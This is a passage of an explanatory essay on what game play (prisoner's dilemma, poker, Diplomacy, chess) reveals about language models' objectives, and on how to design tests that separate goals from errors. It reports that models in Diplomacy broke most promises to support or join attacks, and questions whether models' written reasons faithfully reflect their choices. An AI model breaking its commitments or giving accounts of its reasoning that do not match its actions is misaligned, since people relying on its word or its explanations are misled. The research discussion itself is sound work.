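The models responded to a shorter game differently from those in the earlier tournaments, although Payne sees "striking parallels" between the two. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its play drastically when the game was likely to end soon, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating. In 2026, GPT-5.2 changed drastically under a deadline, while Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed its average action. Claude went from the most forgiving player to what Payne calls a "calculating hawk". Both the games and the models differed, so these results don't show that newer training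 caused the changes, but they make it hard to argue that a company's models keep the same character from one version to the next.

### Poker and Diplomacy

Poker has standard measures of style. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) put seven models at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands. GPT-5.4 voluntarily put money into 32.0% of hands, the most of any model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro into 14.8%, the fewest. Both lost slightly overall. Grok 4 made 3.34 bets and raises for every call, while Kimi K2 made 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6, which made 2.46 per call, won by far the most chips.

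Betting is one of the main ways to win at poker, so a high ratio may reflect skill rather than a taste for risk. The compulsory bets also rose tenfold during each session, which gives a good player reason to enter more hands later on. A model's average style therefore depends partly on how long it stays in the session.

Singla and colleagues varied one condition by giving some models their notes from a previous session. With the notes, GPT-5.4 won more chips and Kimi and Claude won fewer, but none of these changes was statistically significant, with ten paired sessions per comparison. The comparisons measured winnings, so they don't show whether the models' play styles changed.

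In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to the prompt as a source of objectives. Their poker experiment covered 900,000 hands between ten models, and its prompt told the models to maximise expected value. They reasoned that without this instruction, a model might play cautiously to protect its money or try to be entertaining. This is plausible, and easy to test by playing the same deals with and without the instruction.

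Another measure is how often a model keeps its promises. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and then write their orders in secret. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that language models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral. Some of the broken promises may be mistakes. A support order has to match the other player's move exactly, whereas a player can often stay neutral by doing nothing.

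The paper classes Gemini 2.5 Flash as "diplomatic" and Kimi K2 as "aggressive". But Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time in the harshest prisoner's dilemma tournament, and a version of Kimi K2 was the most passive player in Poker Arena. So even if these labels accurately describe how a model plays one game, they may be useless for predicting how it plays another.

### Moves too weak to interpret

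Liu and colleagues tested 13 language models in more than 800 chess games. None beat Maia-1100, an engine built to play like a human amateur. A few did worse than a player choosing legal moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to give a legal move in the required format. Some gave illegal moves more than 5% of the time even when given a list of legal moves.

Newer models differ widely in playing strength. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave the models no list of legal moves and counted a game as lost after four invalid attempts at a move. On their Elo scale, which sets the weakest model at 0, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 1325, GPT-5.2 reached 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 236.

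A forfeit is almost no evidence about a model's objective, because a player who wants to win, attack or keep the game interesting has reason to avoid it. Weak legal moves are also hard to interpret. A model that has lost track of the board may leave its queen where the opponent can take it, and the mistake may look like a daring sacrifice.

Random errors weaken even well-chosen evidence. Suppose each player in the Go example chooses between moves A and B by coin flip half the time. The win-maximiser then picks A 70% of the time instead of 90%, and the margin-maximiser 35% instead of 20%. Each choice of A now only doubles the odds that the player is the win-maximiser, so an observer would need seven of them, instead of three, to reach odds of 91 to 1.

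Errors can also distort a model's apparent play style. In Game Arena's poker, a second illegal action in a row counts as a check or a fold, the most conservative action available. A model that often makes formatting mistakes will therefore look more cautious than it is.

### Reasons written before the move

Language models can explain each move in writing, which AlphaGo could not. These explanations are most useful for separating goals from beliefs. In a sample of moves from the 75% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only once after mentioning the chance that the match would end. Its explanation gave the expected length of the match as four rounds, when the correct figure was 1.33. Cooperating would have been sensible in a four-round match against an opponent that reciprocates, so the explanation suggests that this seemingly generous move came from an arithmetic error.

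Payne also asked each model to predict its opponent's next action. GPT-5.2's predictions were 43 points too low on average, so overoptimism may explain some of its restraint. But in one game it also described its objective as recovering territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Together, the restrained moves and this stated aim are stronger evidence of an aversion to escalation than the moves alone. The two are not independent evidence, however, since the same preference training could have taught the model to both write and play cautiously.

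Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that the reasons help produce the moves. The models write each reason before the move, so the reason can influence it. The reasons also vary with the moves. In the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled cases where it mentioned the chance of the match ending and 81.6% of those where it didn't. In one match, right after its opponent defected, OpenAI's model wrote that both players had always cooperated, and then cooperated again. Payne and Alloui-Cros think it would probably have defected if it had chosen its move from the true record and invented a reason afterwards.

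These arguments show that the reasons could have caused the moves, but the evidence for each argument has another explanation. The state of a match could affect both what a model mentions and whether it cooperates. The model might also have misread the record before it wrote anything, and the misreading could have produced both the false sentence and the move.

Chess provides more direct evidence that writing out an analysis improves a model's moves. When Liu and colleagues rejected any answer that included reasoning, nearly all the models played poorly. But a model could use the text to keep track of the pieces while giving a false account of why it preferred one move.

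A better test would be to let a model write its reason, change "a 75% chance of ending" to "a 10% chance" only in that text, and then ask for the move. If the model switched from defecting to cooperating, the written reason would have influenced its choice. If its move stayed the same across many such edits, the reasons would probably have little influence on its choices.

### Changing one thing at a time

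Payne and Alloui-Cros kept the payoffs and prompt wording fixed, so their tournaments can't separate the effects of either from those of training. Changing the payoffs would be simple. If the reward for defecting alone fell from 5 points to 3.2, always cooperating with Grim Trigger would earn 4 points even with a 75% chance of the game ending after each round, while always defecting would earn about 3.5. Given its opponent's strategy, a score-maximiser should switch to cooperation. A model that had only learned to associate short games with defection would probably keep defecting.

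Similar changes could test the other influences:

| Possible influence | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar texts | Rename the game and its choices, with the same payoffs | The model plays differently |
| Preference training | Use versions of the model from before and after it | Only the later version shows the style |
| Assigned character | Swap the leaders' descriptions, with the same forces and scenario | The style follows the description |
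| Deadline | Add or remove it within one scenario | GPT-5.2 escalates only when it is present |

Outsiders can run the second test only when a developer releases both versions. The others need only a new prompt or a small change to the game. Payne's mineral-rights scenario would be a good place to start, because removing its deadline would leave the countries, leaders and prize unchanged.
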